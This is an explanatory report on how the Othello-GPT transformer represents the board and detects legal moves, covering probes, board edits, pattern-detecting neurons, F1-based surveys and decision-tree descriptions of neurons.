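# How Othello-GPT works out which moves are legal: many local pattern rules or one compact algorithm

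## The legal-move rule, the model and its board encoding

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained it only on lists of moves, with no board, rules or colours in the data. It still learned to rank a legal move first in almost every position. The network is small enough to analyse in detail, and a short program can check its answers, so it has become a standard test case in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

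Studies of Othello-GPT's neurons suggest that it finds legal moves using hundreds of separate detectors, each tied to particular squares and one direction. A programmer would instead write one short procedure and apply it to every square. Comparing the two approaches requires understanding the legal-move rule, the network's basic structure, and the internal record of the board that the network builds before it predicts a move.

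### The flanking rule

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on an eight-by-eight board. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* allow a move only if it outflanks at least one opposing disc. To outflank discs, the new disc and another of the same colour must enclose an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs. All the discs that the move outflanks, in every direction, then turn over to the mover's colour. A player must move if a legal move is available and otherwise passes. A filled square stays filled, though its colour can change many times in a game.

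The diagram shows the board after Black's first move in the federation's sample game, from the point of view of White, who moves next. M ("mine") marks a white disc, Y ("yours") a black disc, an asterisk a legal move for White, and a dot any other empty square.

```
      0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7
  A   . . . . . . . .
  B   . . . . . . . .
  C   . . * . * . . .
  D   . . Y Y Y . . .
  E   . . * Y M . . .
  F   . . . . . . . .
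  G   . . . . . . . .
  H   . . . . . . . .
```

White's only disc is on E4, so every legal move must flank at least one black disc between the new disc and E4. C2 does so diagonally (over D3), C4 vertically (over D4) and E2 horizontally (over E3). C3 touches three black discs but is illegal, because each line through them reaches an empty square before a white disc. D5 is also illegal, because the row of three black discs to its left has no white disc at the far end, and there is no black disc between D5 and the white disc diagonally below it.

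Square names here follow the diagram, with letters for rows, from A at the top to H at the bottom, and digits for columns, from 0 at the left to 7 at the right. Nanda uses the same system in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Li and colleagues also use letters for rows but count columns from 1, so their C4 is C3 here. Othello players use letters for columns and digits for rows, as *Rules and notation*, the opening chapter of a handbook on the game, explains. The starting position can differ too. Li and colleagues give the four possible first moves as C5, D6, E3 and F4, whereas the federation gives C4, D3, E6 and F5, which is the mirror image. Anyone who carries a square from one paper to another should check it against a diagram first. Layers are numbered from 0 to 7 here, while some papers count from 1.

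### Board patterns and the compact algorithm

In this report, a board pattern is one specific arrangement that makes a move legal: an empty target square, then one to six opponent discs in a straight line, then one of the player's own discs. The move to C2 above is legal because of the pattern "C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 mine". The maximum is six opponent discs because a line has at most eight squares, and the empty square and the player's own disc take up two of them.

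A pattern with n flanked discs covers n + 2 squares, so if it runs to the right, its target can be in any of the 8 rows and the first 7 − n columns, which gives 8(7 − n) placements. Left, up and down give the same number, so there are 32(7 − n) horizontal and vertical patterns. A diagonal pattern must fit both horizontally and vertically, so each of the four diagonal directions has (7 − n)² placements, for a total of 4(7 − n)².

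| Flanked discs (n) | Horizontal and vertical, 32(7 − n) | Diagonal, 4(7 − n)² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 672 | 364 | 1,036 |

Only 960 of the 1,036 patterns can come up in a game. The four centre squares are occupied from the start, which rules out the 19 patterns that target each of them (76 in total). The remaining patterns are spread quite evenly over the 60 squares where players can move. A corner has 18 patterns, any other edge square 16, a square in the next ring 15, and a square in the ring around the centre 17.

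Li and colleagues describe the rule as an OR on top of ANDs. Each pattern is an AND because it requires an empty target square, an opponent disc on every flanked square and one of the player's own discs on the end square. The OR is over patterns that share a target, so a move is legal if at least one of them is present. Each direction can have at most one such pattern, because the end square must be the first square without an opponent disc. A legal move therefore has between one and eight patterns present.

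One way to determine legality is therefore to keep a list of 960 patterns and check each. A program would normally do this instead:

```
for each empty square s:
    for each of the 8 directions d:
        t = the next square from s in direction d
        n = 0
        while t is on the board and holds an opponent disc:
            t = the next square from t in direction d
            n = n + 1
        if n >= 1 and t is on the board and holds an own disc:
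            s is legal
```

This is the compact algorithm, which applies the same test to every square, direction and length of line. The list of pattern rules and this algorithm give identical answers on every possible board. A perfect score for legal moves therefore cannot show which of them a network resembles, and the evidence has to come from inside the network.

### The model and its training

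Li and colleagues used a GPT-style transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer, and a width of 512, so it represents each move in the sequence with 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) lists its size as 25.3 million parameters and its maximum input length as 59 moves, one short of a full game. The training set held 20 million synthetic games in which both sides played random legal moves.

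Training penalized the network by −log p, where p was the probability it had given to the move actually played. Because the games were played at random, each of the K legal moves in a position was equally likely to come next. The average penalty is therefore lowest when the network predicts a uniform distribution over the legal moves, with probability 1/K for each and zero for everything else. This distribution depends only on the current board and whose turn it is, so strategy and the rest of the game's history don't improve the prediction.

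The trained network comes close to this ideal. In a handful of games, Nanda reports log probabilities of around −2 for legal moves and −11 for illegal ones, or roughly one in seven against one in 60,000. Li and colleagues found that on games outside the training set, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a version trained on games between human experts, the figure was 5.17%. Nearly all the later work on legality uses the network trained on random games.

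Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, repeated the test on the released weights and found that the model's top move was legal in 58,958 of 58,992 positions, or 99.94%. The rate fell to 98.67% just after a pass. Passes are harder because the input does not mark them, so the network has to infer from the position that the same player has moved twice.

Checking only the top-ranked move is a lenient test, since a network could pass by finding one legal move in each position and ignoring the others. Cao and colleagues summed the probability on illegal moves and found that it grows as the game goes on but stays near or below 7%.

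To test whether the network had memorised its training games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible first moves and withheld every game that began with it, a quarter of the game tree. A new network trained on 20 million of the remaining games had an error rate of 0.02%, which rules out recall of whole move sequences. The result is much weaker evidence about how the network works out which moves are legal. Local patterns such as "C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 mine" turn up whichever way a game begins, so a network with many pattern detectors would have done as well as one with a general procedure.

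### Inside the transformer

The network works on all positions in the move list in parallel. For each position it keeps a vector of 512 numbers, the residual stream, which begins as a learned code for the latest move. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps of a layer as

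x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads are the only components that copy information from earlier positions in the list to the current one. The MLP, or feed-forward block, then works on the current position alone. Each layer's MLP has 2,048 neurons, and each neuron has 512 input weights. The neuron multiplies each weight by the matching entry of the residual stream, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a curve that stays close to zero for negative inputs, which gives the neuron's activation. It then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. L5N100 is short for neuron 100 of layer 5.

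After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into one raw score per square, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a running sum, researchers can calculate how much each head and neuron contributed along any direction in it. Much of the analysis of Othello-GPT relies on this calculation.

It also depends on ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero, or to its average over many games, and seeing what the network then gets wrong. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages spare capacity. Nanda saw signs that the last layer compensates when an earlier part of the network changes. The errors after an ablation may therefore understate what the component normally does.

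A single layer of Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons, more than twice the number of board patterns, and the whole network has 16,384. That is enough to have a neuron for every pattern, so a lack of room cannot have forced the model to find a compact procedure.

### The board encoding

Whether a move is legal depends on the state of the board, but the network's input contains only moves. Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A linear probe is a classifier, trained separately from the network, to predict some property from weighted sums of the residual stream's 512 numbers. Here the property was whether a given square was black, white or empty.

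Linear probes did badly, with an error rate that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a fundamentally nonlinear way.

Later work overturned that conclusion. Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to white on one square and black on another when one player was to move, and to the reverse when it was the other's turn. Relative to the player about to move, the neuron always responded to the same pattern. Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes on the labels mine, yours and empty, and got 94.8% accuracy early in the network, 99% about halfway through and 99.6% at the best layer. In the same comparison, linear probes for black and white stayed at 75%.

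Some arithmetic shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t is +1. If the network stores m along some direction, a linear probe can find it. But a linear probe only adds, so it cannot compute m × t, and it cannot determine the colour from m alone because the turn keeps changing during a game. Nanda guesses that the nonlinear probes extracted both m and t and multiplied them.

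The relative labels also suit the task, because the network predicts moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc turns Black's legal moves into White's. With discs labelled as mine and yours, there are 960 patterns to recognise, instead of the 1,920 there would be with black and white.

By the formulas of Nanda and colleagues, the column of their results that reaches 99% holds the input to layer 4, but *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) places the same result at the end of layer 4. The difference matters because later results depend on where the encoding is complete. The 2025 paper's reading looks right, because the first column already shows 90.9%, which is far too high for a vector that holds only the latest move. For that vector, Nanda and colleagues measured just 76.8% on the easier question of whether a square is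 empty.

A probe's high accuracy does not by itself show that the network has worked out the board, because the probe may be scoring well on facts that are easy to read from the input. Garg measured how well one can guess the board without flipping any discs, using only which squares have been played, by whom and how long ago, and got about 80%. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5% in this test, below the guess, so its accuracy can be explained without flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the guess and perfect accuracy and shows that this encoding does reflect captures.

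Each square takes up two directions in the residual stream: one that separates mine from yours, and one that separates empty from filled. For 64 squares this comes to 128 of the 512 dimensions, by Nanda's estimate, a large share for a single kind of information. (The directions for different squares may have structure in common, which Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg's *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) brings out by treating square and colour as separate factors.)

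### Editing the board

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues edited the residual stream until the probe's output for a chosen square changed, then let the remaining layers run. They compared the resulting predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. If N moves were legal there, they took the network's top N predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per case without the edit and 0.12 with it. On a second set of boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is hard to explain by memorization, since no training game contained such a board.

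These edits needed repeated numerical optimisation against a nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues replaced that with one addition per layer,

x' = x + α · p

where p is the probe's direction for mine, yours or empty at the chosen square and α sets the strength. Changing a disc's owner in this way left 0.10 errors per case, against 2.72 with no edit. Erasing a disc left 0.02. Every wrong move in the top N pushes out a right one, so each slip counts twice, and 0.10 errors amounts to about one misplaced move in twenty cases.

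Li and colleagues also used edits to map which squares matter for a given prediction. They changed the internal state of each square in turn and recorded how far the probability of the top move fell. The squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. Where a move flanked several discs in a line, only the disc nearest the target seemed to count, as the rule requires. If a line reads empty, opponent, opponent, own, changing the second opponent disc to an own disc keeps the move legal because the first is still flanked, but changing the first leaves nothing flanked. When two separate lines each made a move legal, editing one of them did not remove the move. So the network follows the OR and the ANDs of the rule rather closely, as both the list of patterns and the loop would.

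In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin replaced the whole board rather than one square, using a retrained copy of the network. Baldwin ran the linear probe backwards to turn a board from a different game into a vector of 512 numbers, then overwrote the residual stream with it after the fourth layer. This erased everything in the stream that the probe does not capture. The predictions still separated legal from illegal moves on the substituted board, though less cleanly than normal. Over roughly 28,000 substitutions, the fourth and fifth layers were the best places to make them. Attention brought the true game back in after earlier substitutions, and later ones left the network too little computation to work out the moves. The later layers therefore need little besides the board encoding to find the legal moves.

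In one of Baldwin's edits to a single square, changing the owner of a corner disc also changed its diagonal neighbour, and the model's predictions went wrong in a way that matched the unintended board. It remains unclear whether the network's own directions for the two squares overlap or the probe had picked up a correlation between them.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the residual stream at the end of layer 5 holds a second copy of the board outside the probe directions. If it did, a neuron could read legality from that copy, and anyone who looked only at the probe directions would misread what the neuron does. The team trained a probe for each square on 50,000 games, and it reached 99.4% accuracy on held-out games. They then removed everything along the probe's two directions for that square from the stream and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was 33%,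 which is chance for three equally common states.

The figure is slightly odd because the three states are not equally common, and Li and colleagues note that always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Perhaps the score was balanced across the states, or the probe had no constant term and so couldn't make a constant guess. Either way, the large drop from 99.4% makes a second linear copy at that depth very unlikely. The test could have missed a nonlinear copy, but that matters less because a neuron first takes a weighted sum of the stream. A neuron in the next layer that responds to a square's state has to get it from the directions the probes found, unless it reconstructs the state from something nonlinear.

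### Two separate questions

Locating the board encoding divides the problem of how Othello-GPT predicts legal moves in two. Nanda proposed treating the encoding as a checkpoint, so that one can study the circuits that compute the board from a list of moves independently of the circuits that compute the legal moves from the board.

Computing the board is arguably the harder task. A program would start from the opening position and update it move by move, up to 60 times. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it has only 8 layers and has to compute the board for every point in the game in parallel. Working out the legal moves once the board is known is a narrower problem. The inputs are 64 squares with three states each, the outputs are 60 scores, and the correct function is known exactly.

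The division is only approximate. Nanda sometimes had to edit the board a layer earlier than usual for the edit to work, which suggests that the encoding fills in over several layers. From about move 30 onwards, the order can reverse. Nanda and colleagues found positions in which the network's top predictions were all correct at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Simpler cues may be enough on a nearly full board, where most empty squares are legal anyway. But edits to the encoding also work at that stage, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per case, so the network still uses the board encoding even if it takes some shortcuts.

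The model could get from the board to the legal moves using the list of 960 patterns, the compact loop, or a mixture of the two. An early hint came from L5N1393, the neuron that first led Nanda to the relative labels. Its input weights line up with the probe directions for C0 empty, D1 yours and E2 mine, which together make up a single board pattern.

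## Neurons that detect flanking patterns

A single MLP neuron can check for a board pattern such as "C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 mine" because the residual stream encodes each of those facts along its own direction. The neuron adds up its inputs along these three directions and activates only if the total is high enough.

### How one neuron tests a pattern

Take the pattern from the earlier diagram, "C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 mine". The numbers here are invented, but the steps are those of any MLP neuron in the network. Suppose the encoding supplies two readings per square. The emptiness reading e is 1 for an empty square and 0 for a filled one. The ownership reading o is +1 for mine, −1 for yours and 0 for an empty square. A neuron whose input weights line up with the three conditions might compute

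z = 4·e(C2) − 4·o(D3) + 4·o(E4) − 10

The −10 is the neuron's bias, a fixed number added to every sum. The neuron's activation function, GELU, then multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged.

| C2 | D3 | E4 | z | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yours | mine | 2 | 1.95 |
| empty | yours | empty | −2 | −0.05 |
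| empty | yours | yours | −6 | 0.00 |
| empty | mine | mine | −6 | 0.00 |
| filled | yours | mine | −2 | −0.05 |

The bias makes this an AND by ensuring that the sum is positive only when all three conditions hold. Without it, a board that met two of them would produce two thirds of the full response.

The neuron's output weights turn the detection into a prediction. If its output vector adds 1.5 to C2's logit per unit of activation, the full pattern raises that logit by about 2.9, which multiplies the odds of C2 against any other move by about 19. When one condition fails, the logit changes by less than 0.1.

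One such neuron would not be enough to make the model treat a move as legal. The log probabilities that Nanda reports imply a gap of about 9 between the logits of legal and illegal moves. Covering most of that gap would take three contributions of 2.9, so several components probably have to push each move's logit in the same direction.

Adding up contributions also only approximates the OR in the legality rule. If a second line also makes C2 legal and another neuron detects it, the logit rises by 5.9 instead of 2.9. The model would then give C2 about 19 times the probability of a move that only one line makes legal, although training rewards equal probabilities for all legal moves. Something later in the network has to even out this difference.

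### Two real pattern neurons

Nanda came across L5N1393 through an experiment on the first 30 moves of one game. Changing the last of these moves from H0 to G0 made C0 illegal where it had been legal. Nanda then used activation patching, which means copying one component's activation from the original run into the changed run and measuring how much of the original prediction returns. Copying L5N1393 alone restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit. Copying any single neuron in the opposite direction, from the changed run into the original, did little damage to the prediction. Nanda attributes this to the spare capacity that dropout encourages.

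The neuron's direct effect on C0 is smaller than the 75%, because restoring the neuron also changed others in layers 6 and 7, including one in layer 7 that had been strongly lowering C0's logit.

Nanda looked at the 30 positions where neuron L5N1393 was most active, out of 3,000 from 50 games, to see what it responds to. In all 30, D1 was yours and E2 was mine, which fits the pattern in its input weights (C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 mine). The probe directions for all the squares accounted for 64% of the neuron's input weights. Those directions span about 124 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, so the share for random weights would be around 24%, if the measure is squared length. The neuron reads mainly from the board encoding, but about a third of its input comes from somewhere else.

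That remainder may matter, because the pattern does not fully explain when the neuron is active. Nanda plotted the neuron's activations separately for positions with and without the pattern. Nearly all the high activations occurred in positions with the pattern, but the neuron was inactive in many such positions. The three conditions therefore seem necessary but not sufficient, and the neuron may also depend on something else that Nanda did not identify.

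L5N1393 raises C0's logit strongly and D1's slightly. The increase for D1 is odd because D1 holds a disc whenever the pattern is present, so it cannot be a legal move. Such a small increase may be harmless if other components keep the logits of filled squares low.

Many other neurons also appeared to act mainly on one move when Nanda calculated how the most active neurons in each layer change the logits. In layer 4, the neurons whose activity varied most had output vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 to the direction for a single move's logit (1 is perfect alignment). Nanda had first taken these for neurons that record whether a square is empty, an easy mistake because the probe's direction for "this square is empty" overlaps with the direction for "this square is a good move".

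Pattern neurons also appear in a separately trained model. Wong (2025) trained a transformer with 6 million parameters on six-by-six Othello and got a top-move error rate of 0.03%. The model's neuron L5N415 has the same design as the pattern neurons in the larger model. It has input weights for F2 empty, F3 yours and F4 mine (in Wong's labelling of the squares), and its output raises the logit for F2.

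Wong noticed that, in the small model, the direction that raises F2's logit overlaps with the directions for "E3 yours" and "D4 mine", two conditions of a diagonal pattern that would also make F2 legal. When L5N415 promotes F2 because of a straight line, it therefore also shifts the board encoding towards a diagonal that may not exist. Wong uses this to explain why the probes become less accurate in the last layers. Wong also suggests that the model no longer needs an accurate board once it has worked out the legal moves, so the lost accuracy may matter little.

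### Scoring a neuron as a detector

Individual examples don't show how common such neurons are. In 2024 a team of four researchers searched the whole network for them. They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no classifier that is "on" when its activation exceeds a threshold, and measured how well "on" coincided with certain board patterns across 60,000 board states. Singh and colleagues, who include two members of that team, describe their own study as a direct extension of this work.

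Plain accuracy would be a poor measure, because any one pattern is absent from most boards. If a pattern occurs in 1,200 of the 60,000 positions, a neuron that is never on is right 98% of the time. The team used the F1 score, which ignores the positions where the pattern is absent and the neuron is off. It combines precision, the share of the neuron's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of the pattern's occurrences that the neuron catches:

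F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a neuron is on in 1,195 positions, including 1,190 of the 1,200 that contain the pattern. Its precision is 1,190/1,195, or 99.6%, and its recall is 1,190/1,200, or 99.2%. Its F1 score is 0.994, while a neuron that is never on scores 0.

The 2024 survey uses two F1 cut-offs, 0.99 and 0.9. A cut-off of 0.99 allows about two errors, counting both misses and false alarms, for every 100 correct detections. A cut-off of 0.9 allows about 22, roughly eleven times as many.

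### How many patterns have a detector

In Othello-GPT, 610 neurons each have an F1 above 0.99 for detecting a set of patterns that all make the same move legal. This is about 4% of the network's neurons, or an average of ten for each of the 60 playable squares. Most are in the second half of the network, with few in layers 0 to 2, which fits the evidence that the board encoding is not complete until about the middle.

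The team found that neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 that each serve a single move detect 75.2% of all patterns with an F1 above 0.99. When the team included all neurons with an F1 above 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%. This appears to change both the cut-off and the set of eligible neurons, so the figures do not show how much each change contributed to the rise.

The team put the total number of patterns at 1,036, which includes the 76 impossible ones that target the centre squares. They did not state whether those 76 were in the denominator of the percentages. If they were, no neuron could have detected them, and coverage of the patterns that matter is considerably higher:

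| | F1 above 0.99, single-move neurons in layers 4–6 | F1 above 0.9, restriction relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported coverage | 75.2% | 90.6% |
| Patterns detected, if the total is 1,036 | 779 | 939 |
| Share of the 960 possible patterns | 81.1% | 97.8% |
| Possible patterns with no detector | 181 | 21 |

If the denominator was already 960, the reported percentages need no correction, and the numbers of possible patterns without a detector are 238 and 90. The survey's description doesn't settle which denominator was used. It gives a total of 1,036, but also a range of 15 to 18 patterns per square, which fits only the 60 playable squares because each centre square has 19.

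These percentages count every pattern equally, even though a line with six flanked discs is much rarer than a line with one and might hardly appear in 60,000 positions. If the undetected patterns are mostly long ones, the share of legal moves in real games that have a detector is higher than these percentages. The evidence on the longest patterns is also thin, because a handful of positions is too few for a reliable score.

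Errors in the board encoding may also lower some scores. Singh and colleagues measured 99.4% accuracy per square. At that accuracy, a perfect AND over three squares would detect its pattern 98.2% of the time, for an F1 of at most 0.991, and one over eight squares would detect its pattern 95.3% of the time, for an F1 of at most 0.976. These figures assume that the errors are independent and that the neurons receive the same board information as the probes. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows that a neuron could score below 0.99 even if it computed its AND perfectly.

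### Why one neuron covers several patterns

The survey scored each neuron against a union of patterns, counting its activation as correct if any pattern in the set was present. This was necessary because many neurons respond to more than one pattern. Some of them must do so, since 610 neurons cover more than 700 patterns.

Scoring a neuron that detects several patterns on one pattern at a time would make it look worse than it is. For example, a neuron might perfectly detect two patterns, one present in 800 positions and the other in 400, with no overlap. Its F1 would be 1 against the union of the two patterns but only 0.8 against the more common one, because the other 400 activations would count as false alarms.

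Patterns along the same line are easy to combine, since they share most of their conditions. Suppose one neuron has to cover both "C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 mine" and the longer "C2 empty, D3 yours, E4 yours, F5 mine". With the same readings as before, these invented weights do it:

z = 12·e(C2) − 12·o(D3) + 4·o(E4) + 4·o(F5) − 8·e(E4) − 22

When C2 is empty and D3 is yours, the first two terms supply 24 and the rest of the line decides the outcome.

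| E4 | F5 | z | Does the line make C2 legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine | mine | 10 | yes |
| mine | empty | 6 | yes |
| mine | yours | 2 | yes |
| yours | mine | 2 | yes |
| yours | empty | −2 | no |
| yours | yours | −6 | not by these two patterns |
| empty | mine | −2 | no |
| empty | empty | −6 | no |
| empty | yours | −10 | no |

If C2 is filled or D3 is not yours, z is never above −2. The neuron is therefore on exactly when one of its two patterns is present. Its activation still varies from about 2 to 10 depending on the state of squares that don't affect legality, and an on-off score doesn't measure this variation.

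Patterns in different directions are harder. C2 is also legal if D2 is yours and E2 is mine, straight down the column. Consider four boards on which C2 is empty and exactly two of the squares D3, E4, D2 and E2 are filled:

- D3 yours and E4 mine (legal)
- D2 yours and E2 mine (legal)
- D3 yours and E2 mine (not legal along either line)
- D2 yours and E4 mine (not legal along either line)

Each condition holds on one of the two legal boards and one of the two illegal boards, so a weighted sum of the squares has the same total over both pairs. If both legal boards exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one illegal board does too. A neuron that reads only the separate squares therefore cannot classify all four boards correctly.

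A neuron might still have a high F1 for patterns in several directions because these troublesome boards are too rare in real games to affect the score much. Alternatively, the neuron may use something that earlier neurons have already computed, such as the rising logit for the move itself. It would then respond to an earlier computation of legality instead of testing the board directly. F1 cannot distinguish these possibilities because it measures only whether the neuron is on at the right times. The input weights are better evidence, so detailed readings of neurons like L5N1393 still matter alongside the survey.

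Some neurons have a non-zero activation at every move of every game. They score perfectly without detecting anything, because at least one of the 960 patterns is present whenever the player to move has a legal move, so a neuron that is always on matches the union of all patterns without error. To exclude these, the team kept only neurons whose patterns all make the same move legal. This filter may also have removed some real detectors that respond to patterns for two or three moves, so 610 is probably a conservative count.

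### How move scores develop through the layers

If detectors in successive layers each add to a move's logit, the gap between legal and illegal moves should widen gradually. The 2024 team checked this with the logit lens, which applies the network's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. Legal moves gained score and illegal moves lost it from layer to layer, and the team found this pattern consistent across games and stages of play. The board encoding mostly settled by about layer 5 and the legal moves in the last two layers, but there was no sharp boundary between these stages, and even very early layers gave some indication of which moves were legal.

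Nanda had similarly found that, in a single game, the MLPs of layers 5 and 6 and the attention heads of layer 7 had the largest direct effects on the logits. These results support the idea that the process is spread over several layers, but they do not show that pattern neurons are responsible for all of it, because the logit lens adds up the effects of every component.

The early signs of legality may partly reflect which squares are empty. The direction that represents a square as empty overlaps with the direction for that square's logit, so the logit lens gives every empty square a higher score once the network has represented it as empty. Since a filled square is never legal, this partly separates legal from illegal moves before the network has computed whether a move flanks anything.

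Illegal squares next to a disc, such as C3 in the earlier diagram, scored higher than other illegal squares but lower than legal ones. The team suspected that the model had learned a rule of thumb that a move should have an occupied neighbour.

Overlap between directions is another possible explanation, and it needs no separate rule. Wong found that, in the six-by-six model, the direction for A1's logit overlaps with the directions for A1 empty, B2 yours and C3 mine. If the full-size model is similar, a square that meets two of the three conditions will get part of the score for a legal move, even if no pattern neuron is on.

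Cao and colleagues sort illegal moves on empty squares into finer groups, which should make it possible to tell the two explanations apart. The groups include squares that touch no disc, squares that touch only the mover's own discs, and squares beside opposing discs that the move would not flank. A rule about occupied neighbours would treat the last two groups alike, whereas overlapping directions should favour squares beside opposing discs.

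### Clock neurons

Some neurons track the move number, regardless of which moves the players have made. The 2024 team called them clock neurons and gave neuron 18 of layer 0 as an example. The network adds a learned code for each position in the sequence to the code for the move, which provides information about how far the game has gone. The team found evidence that clock neurons respond to this position code.

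The move number helps to predict legality because the discs spread outwards from the centre. Corner and edge moves are never legal in the first few turns, rarely legal early on, and more likely to be legal later. A clock neuron could therefore lower the scores of edge moves at the start of a game and raise them towards the end. The team hypothesised this but had not worked out how the model uses these neurons. Nanda also noticed neurons in layer 7 that seemed to specialise in the first move.

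### Which of these rules are exact

The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT relies on many independent heuristics. The rules it uses for legal moves differ considerably in reliability.

A board pattern is a local rule with no exceptions. If C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine, then C0 is a legal move, whatever the rest of the board looks like. Any errors come from the neuron that applies the rule or from a board encoding that has a square wrong, and they are rare at an F1 above 0.99.

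A legal square always has an occupied neighbour, but squares with occupied neighbours are often illegal, so using this rule to promote moves is a heuristic. The move number is even weaker evidence. It can rule out some squares completely in the first few moves, but after that it only shifts the odds.

Some of the model's rules for deciding who owns a disc are more clearly heuristics. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* describes a layer 1 neuron that pushes three squares in a column towards "yours" when a particular edge move is played and the two squares next to it are filled. In 7 of 50 games, it did so when at least one of those two squares was really "mine". A pattern neuron with an F1 above 0.99 must be wrong far less often. Calling the model a set of heuristics therefore describes how it computes the board better than how it gets from the board to legal moves, where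 most of the known detectors apply correct rules to particular squares.

The team's survey could not rule out that Othello-GPT learned a single succinct algorithm alongside these rules. They looked for neurons that match individual patterns, and would have found the same 610 whether or not a more general procedure was running in the rest of the network. There are detectors for most patterns, but experiments that remove or replace them are needed to measure how much the model's performance depends on them.

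## Describing neurons as logical formulas

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), which counted 610 pattern neurons, could find only rules that were already on its list of board patterns. Singh and colleagues started from the neurons instead. For each neuron, they used an algorithm to find which facts about the game best predict its activation, then turned the result into a readable formula.

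### From a tree to a formula

The algorithm fits a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the game. Singh and colleagues fitted one tree per neuron on 6,000 games, with each prediction using at most four questions. The questions cover whether a given square is mine, yours or empty, which move was played last, and which discs that move flipped. The answers come from the true state of the game, so the tree doesn't depend on the model's own board encoding.

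To choose the number of games, the team fitted trees on sets of 60 to 30,000 games and tested them on 500 others. The number of neurons with an F1 above 0.7 barely rose beyond about 6,000 games. These trees had up to eight questions per path. Deeper trees generally need more data than shallow ones, so 6,000 games should also be enough for trees with up to four.

Fitting starts with all positions in one group. The algorithm tries every available question and keeps the one that splits the group into the two subgroups with the most uniform activations. It repeats this within each new group and stops after four rounds, with at most 16 groups, called leaves. For each position, the tree predicts the average activation in that position's leaf.

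Take an invented neuron on the diagonal that L5N1393 responds to. Its activation is 4 when either "C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 mine" or the longer "C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 yours, F3 mine" is present, and 0 otherwise. The fitted tree might be:

```
Is C0 empty?
  no:  0.0
  yes: Is D1 yours?
    no:  0.0
    yes: Is E2 mine?
      yes: 4.0
      no:  Is F3 mine?
        yes: 3.6
        no:  0.0
```

Two leaves have high averages. The answers on the path to a leaf form an AND, and the neuron is active if a position follows either path, so the two paths combine into an OR of ANDs:

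```
(C0 empty AND D1 yours AND E2 mine)
OR
(C0 empty AND D1 yours AND E2 not mine AND F3 mine)
```

The last step removes redundant conditions. "E2 not mine" is unnecessary because if E2 were mine, the first line would already be true. That leaves "C0 empty, D1 yours, and either E2 or F3 mine". A single path can also contain redundant conditions. If one answer establishes that a square is not empty and a later one establishes that it is mine, the first is redundant.

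The simplified formula differs slightly from the neuron's true rule. The longer pattern also requires E2 to be yours, which would take a fifth question to check, so the formula is wrong when E2 is empty and F3 is mine. If that describes a tenth of the positions in the second active leaf, the leaf's average is 3.6 instead of 4. A different tree with four questions per path would have been exact. Its third question is "Is E2 yours?", followed by "Is F3 mine?" after a yes and "Is E2 mine?" after a no. The algorithm doesn't find this tree because it picks the best split at each step without considering later splits, and "Is E2 mine?" separates the activations better at the third question.

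### How well the trees fit

Singh and colleagues scored each tree with R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that the tree accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the tree) / (sum of squared errors of always predicting the average)

An R² of 1 means the tree predicts perfectly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an R² above 0.7. Neurons with good fits were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

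This concentration is probably partly because the model finishes encoding the board late, but the choice of features for the trees may also contribute. A neuron in the first layers can't use a complete board encoding, but it could still follow a simple rule about the moves so far. A tree that uses only the current board and the latest move can't directly express such a rule.

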